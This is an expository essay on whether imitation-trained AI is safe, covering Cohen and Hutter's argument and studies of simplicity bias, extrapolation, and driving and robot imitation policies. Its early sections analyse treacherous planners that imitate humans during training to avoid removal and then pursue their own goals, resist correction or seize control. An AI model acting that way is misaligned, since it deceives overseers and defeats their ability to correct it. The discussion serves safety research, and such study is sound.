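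In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a reader objected that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to. This exposes a gap in the argument from elimination. The data counts against the hypothesis that teachers are superhuman planners, who would have acted already, but not against the hypothesis that they have ordinary abilities and would seize power if they ever got the chance. He still expected imitators to be safe because he doubted they would become powerful enough, but he thought weakness was a poor guarantee in the long run. Another reader pointed out that some people want mass death, and that a system could imitate them.

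Cohen and Hutter's second premise, that very few people would accept human extinction even if they had total control, partly answers both readers. The premise seems right, but it is a judgement about human nature. No transcript shows what a person does with total control, so the imitator has to generalise from how people behave with much less power.

### Whether training could leave a planner in place

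Krueger replied that he had in mind something closer to a neural network than to a Bayesian predictor. He suggested that networks learn partly through sudden insights. A network might first discover that people plan, and only later add the limits, heuristics and restrictions of human planning. In between, it would go through a dangerous period of planning without them.

This differs from the Bayesian case, where the limited and unlimited hypotheses are both present from the start. But an unlimited planner would predict many ordinary actions badly, so further training should correct it wherever the limits affect the data. The dangerous period before that correction matters if someone deploys the model too early, or if the planner can somehow resist being corrected.

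A planner might imitate people during training to avoid being removed, then pursue its own goal afterwards. Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019, using examples from reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt it for imitators. The first is that the planner would need to represent itself as part of a world that continues after the current computation. Training keeps the planner in the network only because it predicts well, and predicting well doesn't require that representation. A planner that represents only the effects of its choices within the computation is simpler and predicts just as well.

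Cohen and Hutter's other reason is that the network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's output, and a component that always outputs "yes" could do this just as well. Training should therefore replace the planner with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. Their first reason also looks weaker for a model trained on a lot of text about how developers train AI systems. If the rule about names holds, using these ideas would add little complexity to such a model.

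An imitator has to do some planning, but the planning need not serve a goal of the imitator's own. As Cohen and Hutter point out, a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of their effects. To predict how a teacher will prepare for an exam, the network can run the routine with the teacher's goal and options. To take control of the computer, it would have to run the routine with a different goal and different actions, and predicting the teacher gives no reason to do that.

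### When no hypothesis describes the demonstrator

The argument from elimination needs at least one hypothesis that describes the human demonstrator well, to gain the weight that bad hypotheses lose. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post introducing the pessimistic imitator, explicitly assumes realisability and adds that the imitator can be larger than the demonstrator. This avoids a problem with modelling the whole world, where the model would have to contain itself.

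But the true model can be among the hypotheses and still have an extremely small prior weight. A commenter on the post put the prior probability of the correct model of a human at less than 2^(−10^14). With that weight, the lifetime bound on KL(demonstrator‖imitator) rises from 693 nats, the figure for a 1,000-bit demonstrator, to about 69 trillion nats. Over ten million actions, that is almost seven million nats per action, which is too loose to constrain the imitator.

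The imitator doesn't need an exact model to predict well, however. The inequality behind the guarantee holds for any hypothesis ν, so if ν has a program L bits long, then

KL(demonstrator‖imitator) ≤ L · ln 2 + KL(demonstrator‖ν)

Suppose an approximate model of the person takes a million bits to describe and loses 0.001 nats per action compared with the truth. Over ten million actions, the right-hand side is about 703,000 nats, or 0.07 per action. The imitation is good on average, even though no hypothesis is exactly right. But a total of 703,000 nats still allows many serious mistakes in rare situations.

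The post's author replied to the commenter, arguing that ordinary data would quickly remove most of the wrong models. The outcome would then depend on how much weight the correct model has compared with treacherous ones, which predict just as well for now and deliberately go wrong later. The commenter thought there was a significant chance that the treacherous models outweigh the correct one by a factor of 2^100 or more. Neither had a way to calculate the ratio. If it is that large, and the treacherous models go wrong in the same way at the same time, a Bayesian imitator would follow them.

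Krueger's second step is strongest when every hypothesis is wrong about the person. The imitator then relies on whichever hypotheses fit best, and these may misplace the limits on human planning. The errors would show up mainly outside the training data, where nothing corrects them.

### Why adding rewards changes the conclusion

Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation is probably safe, but Cohen also argues, with Bengio and others, that an agent trained with rewards can turn dangerous even when developers keep it close to an imitator. These positions are compatible, and the link between them is the "cumbersome" hypothesis that people behave normally in most contexts and optimally in a few. The twins in the theorem about new events are hypotheses of this kind. The exception for those few contexts makes a twin improbable, but its probability is still above zero.

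Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exception takes 15 bits to check for the event and 25 for the planner and its goal, or 40 in total. When the event occurs, the twins hold about a trillionth of the posterior. An imitator will meet many such events over its lifetime, but the total risk is bounded because the values of 2^−K(E) for all possible events add up to at most one, for the same reason that the prior weights do. If these twins hold only their guaranteed minimum weight, the probability that one of them ever takes over is at most 2^−25, or about one in 34 million.

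Training an agent with rewards makes the planner's behaviour more likely if it scores well, so the agent doesn't choose among the twins at random. This shift adds at most 40 × ln 2, or about 27.7 nats, of KL divergence. An agent allowed 28 nats could therefore switch every time the event occurs. The figure of one in 34 million doesn't prove that imitation alone is safe, because other dangerous hypotheses may have more weight.

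Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to treat imitators differently from long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. But developers often train a model to imitate people and then train it further with rewards. The argument for safety then applies only to the base policy, before the training with rewards.

The argument for danger also assumes that near-optimal policies are simple for a real network. Cohen and colleagues note that their language-model experiment supports the rest of their reasoning but would also be consistent with this assumption being false. If it is false, a reward-trained model might still need few nats to adopt silence, but it could need far more than 28 to pursue reward as effectively as possible.

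## Measurements of simplicity bias in neural networks

The theorem about new events assumes an imitator whose prior gives an L-bit behaviour a weight of 2^−L. A neural network has no list of programs or explicit prior, but its parameters start out random, and random parameters produce some functions far more often than others. In small networks, researchers can measure how often each function appears and check whether simple functions appear more often.

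### Sampling random networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The networks had ten hidden layers of 40 units each, which is enough to compute any of these functions.

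To measure the prior, Mingard and colleagues gave a network random parameters, ran it on all 128 inputs and recorded its answers as a string of zeros and ones. They did this 100 million times and counted how often each string appeared. They compared each string's frequency with its Lempel-Ziv complexity, a compression-based measure that is low when a string keeps repeating earlier patterns. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and a string of 128 coin flips usually scores high. The measure stands in for description length, which no program can compute exactly. Other measures of complexity gave similar results.

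When the random weights had a standard deviation of 1, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity. The prior in the theorem has the same form.

The probability that a random network computes a particular function of complexity K is roughly proportional to 2^−K, but the number of such functions grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel. There are about 2^100 functions at a complexity of 100 bits, each with a probability proportional to 2^−100, and about 2^10 functions at 10 bits, each with a probability proportional to 2^−10, so the total probability is about the same at each level. A random network is therefore much more likely to compute a particular simple function than a particular complex one, but the function it computes is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

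A slightly weaker bias gives a very different result. If the probability of each function fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, the total probability at each level of complexity would grow as 2^(0.1K). Functions with a complexity of 120 would together be about 1,000 times more probable than those with a complexity of 20.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by raising the standard deviation of the weights to 8, which works in networks whose units apply the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. But the average probability is 2^−128, so even a function with that advantage turns up only about three times in 10^14 samples. Almost all these networks computed complex functions. A strong bias towards simple behaviours over complex ones, compared one at a time, is therefore not enough to support the strong simplicity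 claim, because networks with that bias can still hardly ever produce a simple behaviour.

Some simple functions are also missing from the samples. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a function of five inputs whose outputs, listed with the inputs in numerical order, are 1001 repeated eight times. The function outputs 1 if the last two inputs are the same and 0 otherwise. Although it is very simple, it never appeared in 100 million samples.

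This exception matters because the theorem depends on the guaranteed minimum probability that Solomonoff's prior gives any behaviour with a short description. The formula that Mingard and colleagues fit to networks is an upper limit, which prevents complex functions from being common but allows simple ones to be rare. They also mention a lower limit, but it holds only statistically, so individual functions can fall far below it. A network may therefore give silence little probability even if silence has a very short description.

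### Whether the bias survives training

Mingard and colleagues also trained their networks, because an imitator is a trained network, not a random one. They picked a target function, trained the network on the function's outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training outputs, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the remaining inputs.

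With a standard deviation of 1, the networks did much better than chance on simple targets. Across 1,000 training runs per target, the function they reached most often was typically simpler than the target. The networks with the weaker bias typically reached functions more complex than the target and made many more errors on simple targets. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

The prior has so much influence because, under Bayes' rule, the training answers eliminate the functions that don't fit them and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Mingard and colleagues used this to predict the complexity of the functions that training would reach. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the prior by an estimate of how likely the most accurate functions at that level were to fit the training examples. The predictions captured the main trends in the trained networks.

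That result is important because networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, without referring to a prior. Mingard and colleagues cite their earlier comparison on images and film reviews, in which gradient descent reached functions with roughly the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. They acknowledge that gradient descent may add its own biases.

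Similar patterns appeared on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Larger initial weights made random networks compute more complex functions and trained networks less accurate on new images. But these systems were too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so the argument for them relies on their resemblance to the seven-input case.

### How the preferred rule depends on the amount of data

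In the seven-input experiment, training continued until a network fitted every example. Real demonstrations are noisier, and a simple rule that gets most of them right competes with a longer rule that gets nearly all of them right. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest complete description of the data. The description has two parts:

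total length = L(model) + Σ −log₂ p(label | input)

L(model) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the sum is the number of bits needed to record the labels given the model. A good model makes the sum small because it gives the correct labels high probability. The model with the lowest total of the two also has the highest posterior weight under a 2^−L prior, because taking −log₂ of the prior times the likelihood gives these two terms.

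Suppose an imitator has to predict whether a teacher will explain something or set an exercise. A 20-bit rule predicts an explanation whenever the student's message contains a question mark, and is right 90% of the time. A 200-bit rule bases its prediction on whether the content of the message suggests that the student is confused, and is right 99% of the time. If each rule's confidence matches its accuracy, recording each of the teacher's choices takes 0.469 bits with the short rule and 0.081 bits with the long one. Guessing with equal probabilities requires no rule but takes one bit per choice. The table gives the total length in bits.

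| Examples | Guessing | Short rule | Longer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **20** | 29 | 202 |
| 100 | 100 | **67** | 208 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 489 | **281** |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,710 | **1,008** |

The short rule overtakes guessing at 38 examples. The longer rule takes 180 more bits to describe than the short one but saves 0.388 bits per example, so it overtakes the short rule at 464 examples.

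Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to tell whether the handwritten digit in a picture was below five. In one version, the digit's shape always determined the answer, while its colour matched the answer in 75% of pictures. Small networks relied on colour when trained on few pictures and on shape when trained on many.

In another version, more data made the networks less robust. The experimenters flipped 15% of the labels, so a network using only shape could get at most 85% of them right. Half the pictures used one colour scheme and half used the reverse, so colour was useless by itself. But a pattern in the last column of pixels showed which scheme applied, and a network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with colour to get every label right. Networks trained on a moderate number of pictures relied on shape, but those trained on more pictures relied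 on the patterns and colour, which doesn't work when a picture has a new pattern.

Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the real networks switched gradually, not suddenly as the theory predicts. This agreement is a little less impressive given how Marty and colleagues estimated L. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up how much worse the early networks predicted than the final one. A feature therefore counts as simple if a network learns it quickly. The experiment shows that features which are quick to learn in isolation also win when several compete, but it is weaker evidence that networks favour short computer programs.

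The compression account also differs from the Bayes mixture in the silent teacher example. The mixture keeps every hypothesis, including the silent twins, but a learner that picks the single shortest description never picks a twin, because the exception makes the description longer without helping to encode the training data. Such an imitator would go silent with an unfamiliar student only if its shortest rule for ordinary teaching also produced silence there. A rule like "answer each question in the message" would do so for a message with no questions.

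### When the shortest rule is the wrong one

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. When a shortcut exists, a learner that picks the shortest fitting rule will never pick the intended one, and the rule it does pick can fail on inputs outside the training set.

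One of their examples is a rule that accepts a string if it consists of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training data contains every string of up to four digits, the only correct strings are 01 and 0011. The rule "accept 01 and 0011, and nothing else" fits all the data and may well be shorter than a rule that compares the two counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111. A list of two cases is short, unlike the list needed when the data held 10,000 of a teacher's choices.

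Standard learning theory has a guarantee for short rules, but it doesn't help here. Suppose a rule with a description of L bits fits n examples drawn at random from some source. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.7%. The shortcut and the intended rule both satisfy it, and the shortcut's limit is lower because its L is smaller. The formula does not cover inputs from a different source, where the two rules disagree.

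Yang and colleagues looked for shortcuts in small transformers trained to imitate step-by-step solutions to arithmetic expressions. One kind of model received the whole solution so far, while the other received only the current subproblem. The researchers then planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, a number returned by an early step always equalled the final answer, so a model with access to that number could copy it instead of doing the calculation.

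On new problems of the same kind, models that saw everything were at least 99.7% accurate in all six versions of the experiment. When the experimenters broke the link between the shortcut and the answer, their accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%. In 70% to 99% of cases, depending on the version, these models gave the answer the shortcut predicted. The models that saw only the current subproblem stayed at least 86% accurate.

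Yang and colleagues also prove that some failures of this kind don't require an unfamiliar problem. Suppose a rule that reads the whole solution is shorter than any rule that solves every training subproblem from its text alone. The shorter rule must then get at least one of those subproblems wrong when the subproblem appears without the surrounding text. Otherwise it would also solve them all from their text alone, and by assumption every rule that does so is longer.

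These transformers imitate without reward and were tested outside their training data, so they are closer to the silent teacher than the seven-input networks are. They gave ordinary-looking numbers that came from a simple rule, rather than blank or repetitive output. A preference for simple rules therefore need not produce behaviour that looks simple, and an observer watching only for silence would have missed it. Yang and colleagues report how often the models followed each shortcut but not how many bits each rule takes, so the preference for short descriptions is their explanation of the result, not something they measured.

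Failures like these have led some researchers to recommend a preference against simple solutions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems that puzzled engineers for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a simple solution probably relies on superficial features. The paper uses a network with very little capacity to detect shortcuts. If such a network can do a hard task, the data probably contains a shortcut.

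### Whether a preference for simplicity can be justified

Networks favour simple functions, but the no-free-lunch theorems suggest that, without further assumptions, there is no reason to expect simple functions to be right. Averaged over all 2^128 possible targets in the seven-input setting, every learner's error rate on unseen inputs is one half. A learner that does better than chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on others. It may do only slightly worse on each of them, since about half of all functions have the maximum complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a clear case of worse-than-chance performance with the parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Networks trained on part of this function can do worse than chance on the rest, although its description is very short.

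The proof of the guarantee for short rules never uses simplicity in the ordinary sense, so the guarantee is not the justification for simplicity that it appears to be. Yang and colleagues define a description length as any assignment of numbers to rules for which the values of 2^−length add up to at most one. The theorem would still hold if someone gave the shortest codes to the most bizarre rules. It works because at most 2^k rules can have a code of k bits or fewer, and a wrong rule from a small set is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. Mingard and colleagues make a similar criticism of a well-known 1987 paper called "Occam's Razor", which they say is about small sets of hypotheses rather than simplicity.

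A common reply is that nobody faces all possible targets with equal probability. Mingard and colleagues call having no knowledge about the data "an extremely odd state of affairs". Very little knowledge is enough to make a bias useful. Because the number of functions doubles with each bit of complexity, knowing that the target is at least ten bits below the maximum eliminates more than 99.9% of the candidates. But the case for simplicity then depends on a fact about the world, and someone who doubts that fact in a new situation has no reason to accept the conclusion there.

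Defenders of Solomonoff's prior have tried to do without such a fact. As Mingard and colleagues describe the dispute, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter argue that the prior provides a free lunch for all data that isn't random. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg objects that any string can be made simple by a suitable choice of programming language. That choice stops mattering with unlimited data, but he thinks the argument then amounts to assuming that the data comes from a computable source, and that this assumption is too weak to justify a preference for simplicity. Sven Neth adds that practical versions of the prior have to be computable, and that for these the choice of language can still matter even with unlimited data.

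Kevin Kelly argues that always choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence makes inquiry more efficient, and he claims this may be the only non-circular justification for preferring simple theories. Richard Swinburne treats it as a basic principle that simplicity is evidence of truth, which in effect concedes that the principle can't be derived from anything more fundamental.

Most of this dispute doesn't matter for predicting what an imitator will do, because a network may favour simple functions whether or not it should. The objection about languages is harder to avoid, because the claim that the imitator will fall back on something simple has no content until someone specifies which behaviours are simple for that network. Computing parity and checking whether the last two inputs are the same both take only short programs in ordinary programming languages, but neither is easy for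 these networks to learn.

### From small networks to fine-tuned language models

Nearly all these measurements come from small networks that started with random parameters. Fine-tuning a language model starts from parameters that already encode a great deal of human writing, so the relevant prior is the one left by pretraining, and sampling random parameters gives no information about it. Measuring that prior directly would also be difficult, because a reply in a conversation isn't one of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there is no obvious way to list the possible functions and count how often each appears.

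Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that transformers also favour simple Boolean functions, but they think recent progress in models such as GPT-4 is probably due in large part to biases from the training process, beyond the networks' initial simplicity bias.

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of a complex rule, and so should also let a model adopt the rule after fewer examples. They did not test this. In the example with the two rules for predicting a teacher, if pretraining had already taught the model to recognise a confused student, and this cut the longer rule's description from 200 bits to 40, the model would switch to that rule after 52 examples instead of 464.

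Pretraining may likewise have made an ordinary teacher's reply to the unfamiliar student as simple to describe as silence. Measurements on small networks can't show whether the reply or silence is simpler for a fine-tuned model.

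## How classifiers and driving policies act on unfamiliar inputs

A more direct approach is to show a trained network unfamiliar inputs and record what it does. Image classifiers are convenient to start with because their outputs are short. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions drift towards one constant value as the inputs become less familiar. Many researchers had expected predictions on unfamiliar images to be erratic and overconfident.

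The constant is usually close to the optimal constant solution, which is the single prediction that would minimise average training loss for a model that ignored its input:

f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ loss(f, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the N correct outputs in the training data. For an ordinary classifier, f* is the share of each class in that data, so a network trained on equal numbers of ten kinds of object would drift towards giving each kind a probability of 10%.

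### The evidence for a constant

Kang and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets, which included everyday objects, faces and skin lesions, and one dataset of Amazon reviews. They then tested the networks on inputs such as noisy photographs, sketches, blurred faces and skin images from patients in other countries.

The networks used three kinds of loss. Classifiers used cross-entropy, which is the −log Q loss from imitation training. Networks that estimated a quantity, such as a person's age, predicted a mean and a standard deviation, and their loss was the negative log-likelihood of the true value under the corresponding normal distribution. A third group used squared error to predict the reward for each possible answer.

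To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a separate, low-capacity model to distinguish the training inputs from the test inputs. Its average confidence served as a score, from 0.5 when it couldn't tell the two apart to 1 when it always could. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and types of input. The networks that predicted a standard deviation gave larger ones on unfamiliar inputs, as the optimal constant requires, so the trend can't be explained by every output shrinking.

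Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score has limits. A test set of training images that all share one feature would score as unfamiliar because it is easy to distinguish from the full training set, even though the network would handle it well. The result for Amazon reviews is also weaker than the others, because the researchers tested only on reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the predictions closer to the constant.

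### Why the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming features by its weights and adds a bias, a number that doesn't depend on the input. Kang and colleagues found that features from unfamiliar images line up less well with the directions the weights respond to. The signal therefore shrinks through the later layers, until the biases largely determine the output. The researchers also calculated that a network would output a value close to the optimal constant if the features in a late layer were all zero.

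They also analysed a simplified network with a bias only in its last layer. Training sets this bias according to the labels of the examples nearest the boundary between two classes. The bias matches the optimal constant if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. That condition is plausible but not guaranteed.

This mechanism also helps explain the exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to fool a classifier, produced stronger features than normal images and moved the predictions away from the constant. In the age experiment, blurring the faces had the expected effect, but adding impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels) made the network predict higher ages, further from the average. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. An unfamiliar input therefore leads to the constant only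 if it doesn't trigger the features the network relies on.

Some networks don't approach the training average. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, continues in a straight line outside that range, roughly 6x − 9 on the right. At x = 6 this line gives 27, while the true value is 36 and the average of x² over the training range is 3. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off, but at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

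Rocha and colleagues conclude that both patterns occur, but under different conditions. Networks diverge when they have few inputs, no limit on their outputs and no layers that rescale their features. Language models and image classifiers have many inputs and turn their outputs into probabilities, so Kang's result is more relevant to them. Still, a straight line, a plateau at 20 and the training average are all simple continuations, so "something simple" is too vague to predict which one a network will produce.

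### Average or simple

The constant a network drifts towards depends on the data and the loss. The drift may therefore support the strong simplicity claim less than it seems to, even though a constant is about the simplest function a network can compute. Suppose a driver's throttle was at 0 in six recorded moments and at 0.5 in the other four. The table gives the optimal constant for these data under four losses.

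| Training loss | Optimal constant | What the car would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy over "wait" and "go" | 60% wait, 40% go | Wait or go at random, or always wait if it takes the likelier action |
| Squared error | Throttle of 0.2 | Creep forward |
| Gaussian likelihood | Mean of 0.2, standard deviation of 0.24 | Creep forward, with high stated uncertainty |
| Absolute error | Throttle of 0 | Stay still |

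The same ten moments can produce a car that creeps at the mean throttle of 0.2 if the network is trained with squared error, or a car that never moves if it is trained with absolute error, which selects the median of 0. The driver never used a throttle of 0.2. A preference for simplicity might explain why a network ignores an unfamiliar image, but it doesn't explain why the network would output 0.2 when 0 is at least as simple.

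Many of the classification experiments can't show whether networks default to the training average or to the simplest output on unfamiliar inputs, because equal probabilities are both when the classes are the same size. The networks that predicted rewards are more informative. The best constant prediction, regardless of input, was −3.5 for each of ten classes and 0 for abstaining. If the networks defaulted to the simplest output, they might have predicted the same number for all eleven options. Their predictions instead approached −3.5 and 0, which favours the training average.

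A more direct test would change the average training behaviour but keep the available actions the same. Researchers could train one imitator on transcripts in which teachers explain 60% of the time and set exercises 30% of the time, and another on transcripts with those shares reversed, then test both on the same unfamiliar student. The two imitators' most common responses should differ if imitators fall back on the training average, and match if they fall back on whichever action is simplest.

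If no teacher in the training data was ever silent, the optimal constant prediction gives no weight to silence, however simple silence is. An imitator that moved towards the training average would therefore give the new student a typical mixture of explanations and exercises.

### Abstention as a designed default

Since the loss helps to determine the constant, a developer can choose a loss that makes the constant a safe action. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a model earns +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They used ordinary supervised learning to train a network to predict the reward for each option, and the system chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

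If a class makes up a share p of the training data, always choosing it earns an average of

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−4) = 5p − 4

With ten equal classes, p is 0.1 and the average is −3.5. Abstaining always earns 0, so it becomes the best option as the predictions approach these constants. An ordinary classifier learns only which class is correct. Abstaining is never the correct class, so the classifier's optimal constant gives it no weight.

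The two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and outperformed the classifier, which almost never abstained, by a growing margin. As a benchmark, Kang and colleagues calibrated another classifier on the unfamiliar images and gave it the best threshold for abstaining. The reward predictor came much closer to this benchmark than the ordinary classifier did. Kang and colleagues don't claim that their method beats existing ways of deciding when to abstain.

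Under the formula, abstention is the default only when every class makes up less than 80% of the examples. If one class makes up 90%, its constant is +0.5, and the network chooses that class by default. Even when abstention is the default, there is no guarantee like the one for the pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when its models disagree. An adversarial image can strengthen the network's features, making it less likely to abstain.

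### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Unlike a classifier's predictions, a driving policy's actions affect what it sees next. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies to imitate a program that drove well in a simulator. Each policy received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". Some cars stopped, for example at a red light, and never set off again. The researchers called this the inertia problem and counted a case when the car stood still without trying to use the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

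Nothing rewarded the driving policy for standing still, but it could have learned to do so from the demonstrations. A car that is stationary at one moment is almost always stationary at the next, so low speed predicts no acceleration in the training data. A policy that learns this correlation will tend to stay stopped once it has stopped.

Codevilla and colleagues also found that the problem became more common with more training data. The table shows the percentage of episodes in an empty town that ran out of time, a slightly broader category than inertia failures.

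| Training data | Familiar town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.33% | 1.33% | 12.67% | 4.00% |
| 100 hours | 2.33% | 1.33% | 7.67% | 42.00% |

All the demonstrations came from one town. Codevilla and colleagues argue that extra hours of driving there added more of the same common behaviour but not enough variety. But the correlation between low speed and no acceleration was in the training data whichever town the policy was tested in. The 100-hour policy ran out of time 18 times as often when both the town and the weather were new, so novelty must matter as well. The effect isn't consistent, though, because the 10-hour policy did better with both changes than with a new town alone.

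Correlation and novelty might combine through Kang's mechanism. A new street may produce weaker visual features, while a speed of zero is still familiar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speed of zero contributes −4.6 to the log-odds of moving and a green light contributes +7. The total is +2.4, so the car moves with a probability of about 92%. If the green light contributes only half as much in a new town, the total is −1.1 and the probability falls to about 25%. A policy that always takes the more likely action will then wait indefinitely.

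Codevilla also found that a smaller network with eight convolutional layers lacked the capacity for the more complex actions and learned mainly the segments in which the demonstrator waited at traffic lights. This is some evidence that waiting is easy to learn, although waiting was also common in the data. Another comparison involved two policies that differed only in their random seeds. One often hit other vehicles, while the other tended to stop even when it was in no danger. If chance in training can change the fallback behaviour this much, neither the training data nor a general preference for simplicity fully determines it.

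Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which made it more likely to use visual signs of movement. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a later system with one stage trained to predict whether the car should stop or go. This almost eliminated timeouts, though a few cars still got stuck at traffic lights. Stalled cars were more likely to recover in traffic, where the movement of other vehicles could prompt them to set off. These results fit the explanation that a stationary car stays put because it has too little evidence for moving.

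### Copying the previous action

Engineers often give a policy several recent observations so that it can judge how fast other vehicles are moving, but this can make the policy worse. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the policy may learn to repeat the demonstrator's previous action. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, makes ten decisions per second and then drives off. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts 299 of those 300 decisions correctly, but if it controls the car itself, it never leaves the light.

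They proposed that copying arises when the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily infer the previous action from its observations. To test this, they trained policies on six simulated movement tasks, including walking and hopping, and gave each policy two consecutive observations. They also trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was about 38 times smaller for the imitator. The imitators whose actions were most predictable, relative to the demonstrator's, tended to perform worst. Some imitators of a running robot never started moving.

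The rule "repeat the last action" is very short, but brevity alone doesn't explain why Codevilla's 100-hour policies got stuck more often than the 10-hour policies in a new town with new weather. Under the compression account from the last section, enough data favours a longer rule that makes fewer errors. Suppose the copying rule takes 20 bits to describe, and a rule based on the traffic light takes 200 bits but never makes a mistake. If the copying rule is wrong once in 300 decisions, encoding its errors takes about 0.032 bits per decision. The longer rule therefore gives the shorter total description after about 5,600 decisions, or less than ten minutes of waiting at lights. The 100-hour policies had far more data than that. They may have learned a rule for traffic lights that worked only in the town where they were trained.

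Copying is one form of causal confusion, in which an imitator mistakes something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is already on, while one that can't see it has to watch the road. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the same case as having a hidden common cause, a hazard that makes the driver brake and, through the braking, turns on the light.

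De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs of policies for a simple car-control task, a hopping robot and three Atari games. For comparison, they trained policies with random noise in place of the previous action or, in the games, with unchanged images. All the policies predicted the demonstrator's actions on held-out data almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did.

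They also reproduce driving results by Wang and colleagues. A policy given the car's past path predicted the demonstrator better than one without it, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 compared with 0.989. When driving, however, it covered about half the distance (145 compared with 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions. Testing the policies only on more of the demonstrator's data would therefore have favoured the worse driver.

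De Haan and colleagues propose intervening on the policy's inputs. They train one network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then try different subsets in the environment, or ask the demonstrator what to do where the subsets disagree, and keep the inputs that lead to good actions. A similar intervention could separate the effect of the stopped car's learned correlation with speed from the effect of an unfamiliar street. Researchers could place the car at a green light in a new street and run it once with the true speed reading of zero and once with a false reading of 20 km/h. If it moves only with the false reading, the true reading is keeping it stopped. Repeating both runs in a familiar street would show how much the novelty of the street adds.

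### Newer robot policies

Spurious correlations still affect recent robot policies, but the failures are less uniform. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that require memory, such as entering a seven-digit password on buttons that change position in each episode. Policies that planned 50 actions at a time generalised better than those that planned ten. The researchers also used each policy's internal features to estimate how many buttons it had pressed. With short plans, the error was 7.2 times as high on the policy's own histories as on the demonstrator's. With long plans, it was 2.9 times as high. One likely reason longer plans help is that repeating the last action is a poor way to predict the next 50.

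The researchers then trained the network directly to count the buttons pressed, which is the information the task requires. The count became more accurate on new demonstrations, but its accuracy on the policy's own histories fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations cover too few of the histories a robot will encounter. Their solution is to show the policy only a few important moments, such as each button press, so that an unusual history looks more like a familiar one. In tests on real robots, this method's success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's.

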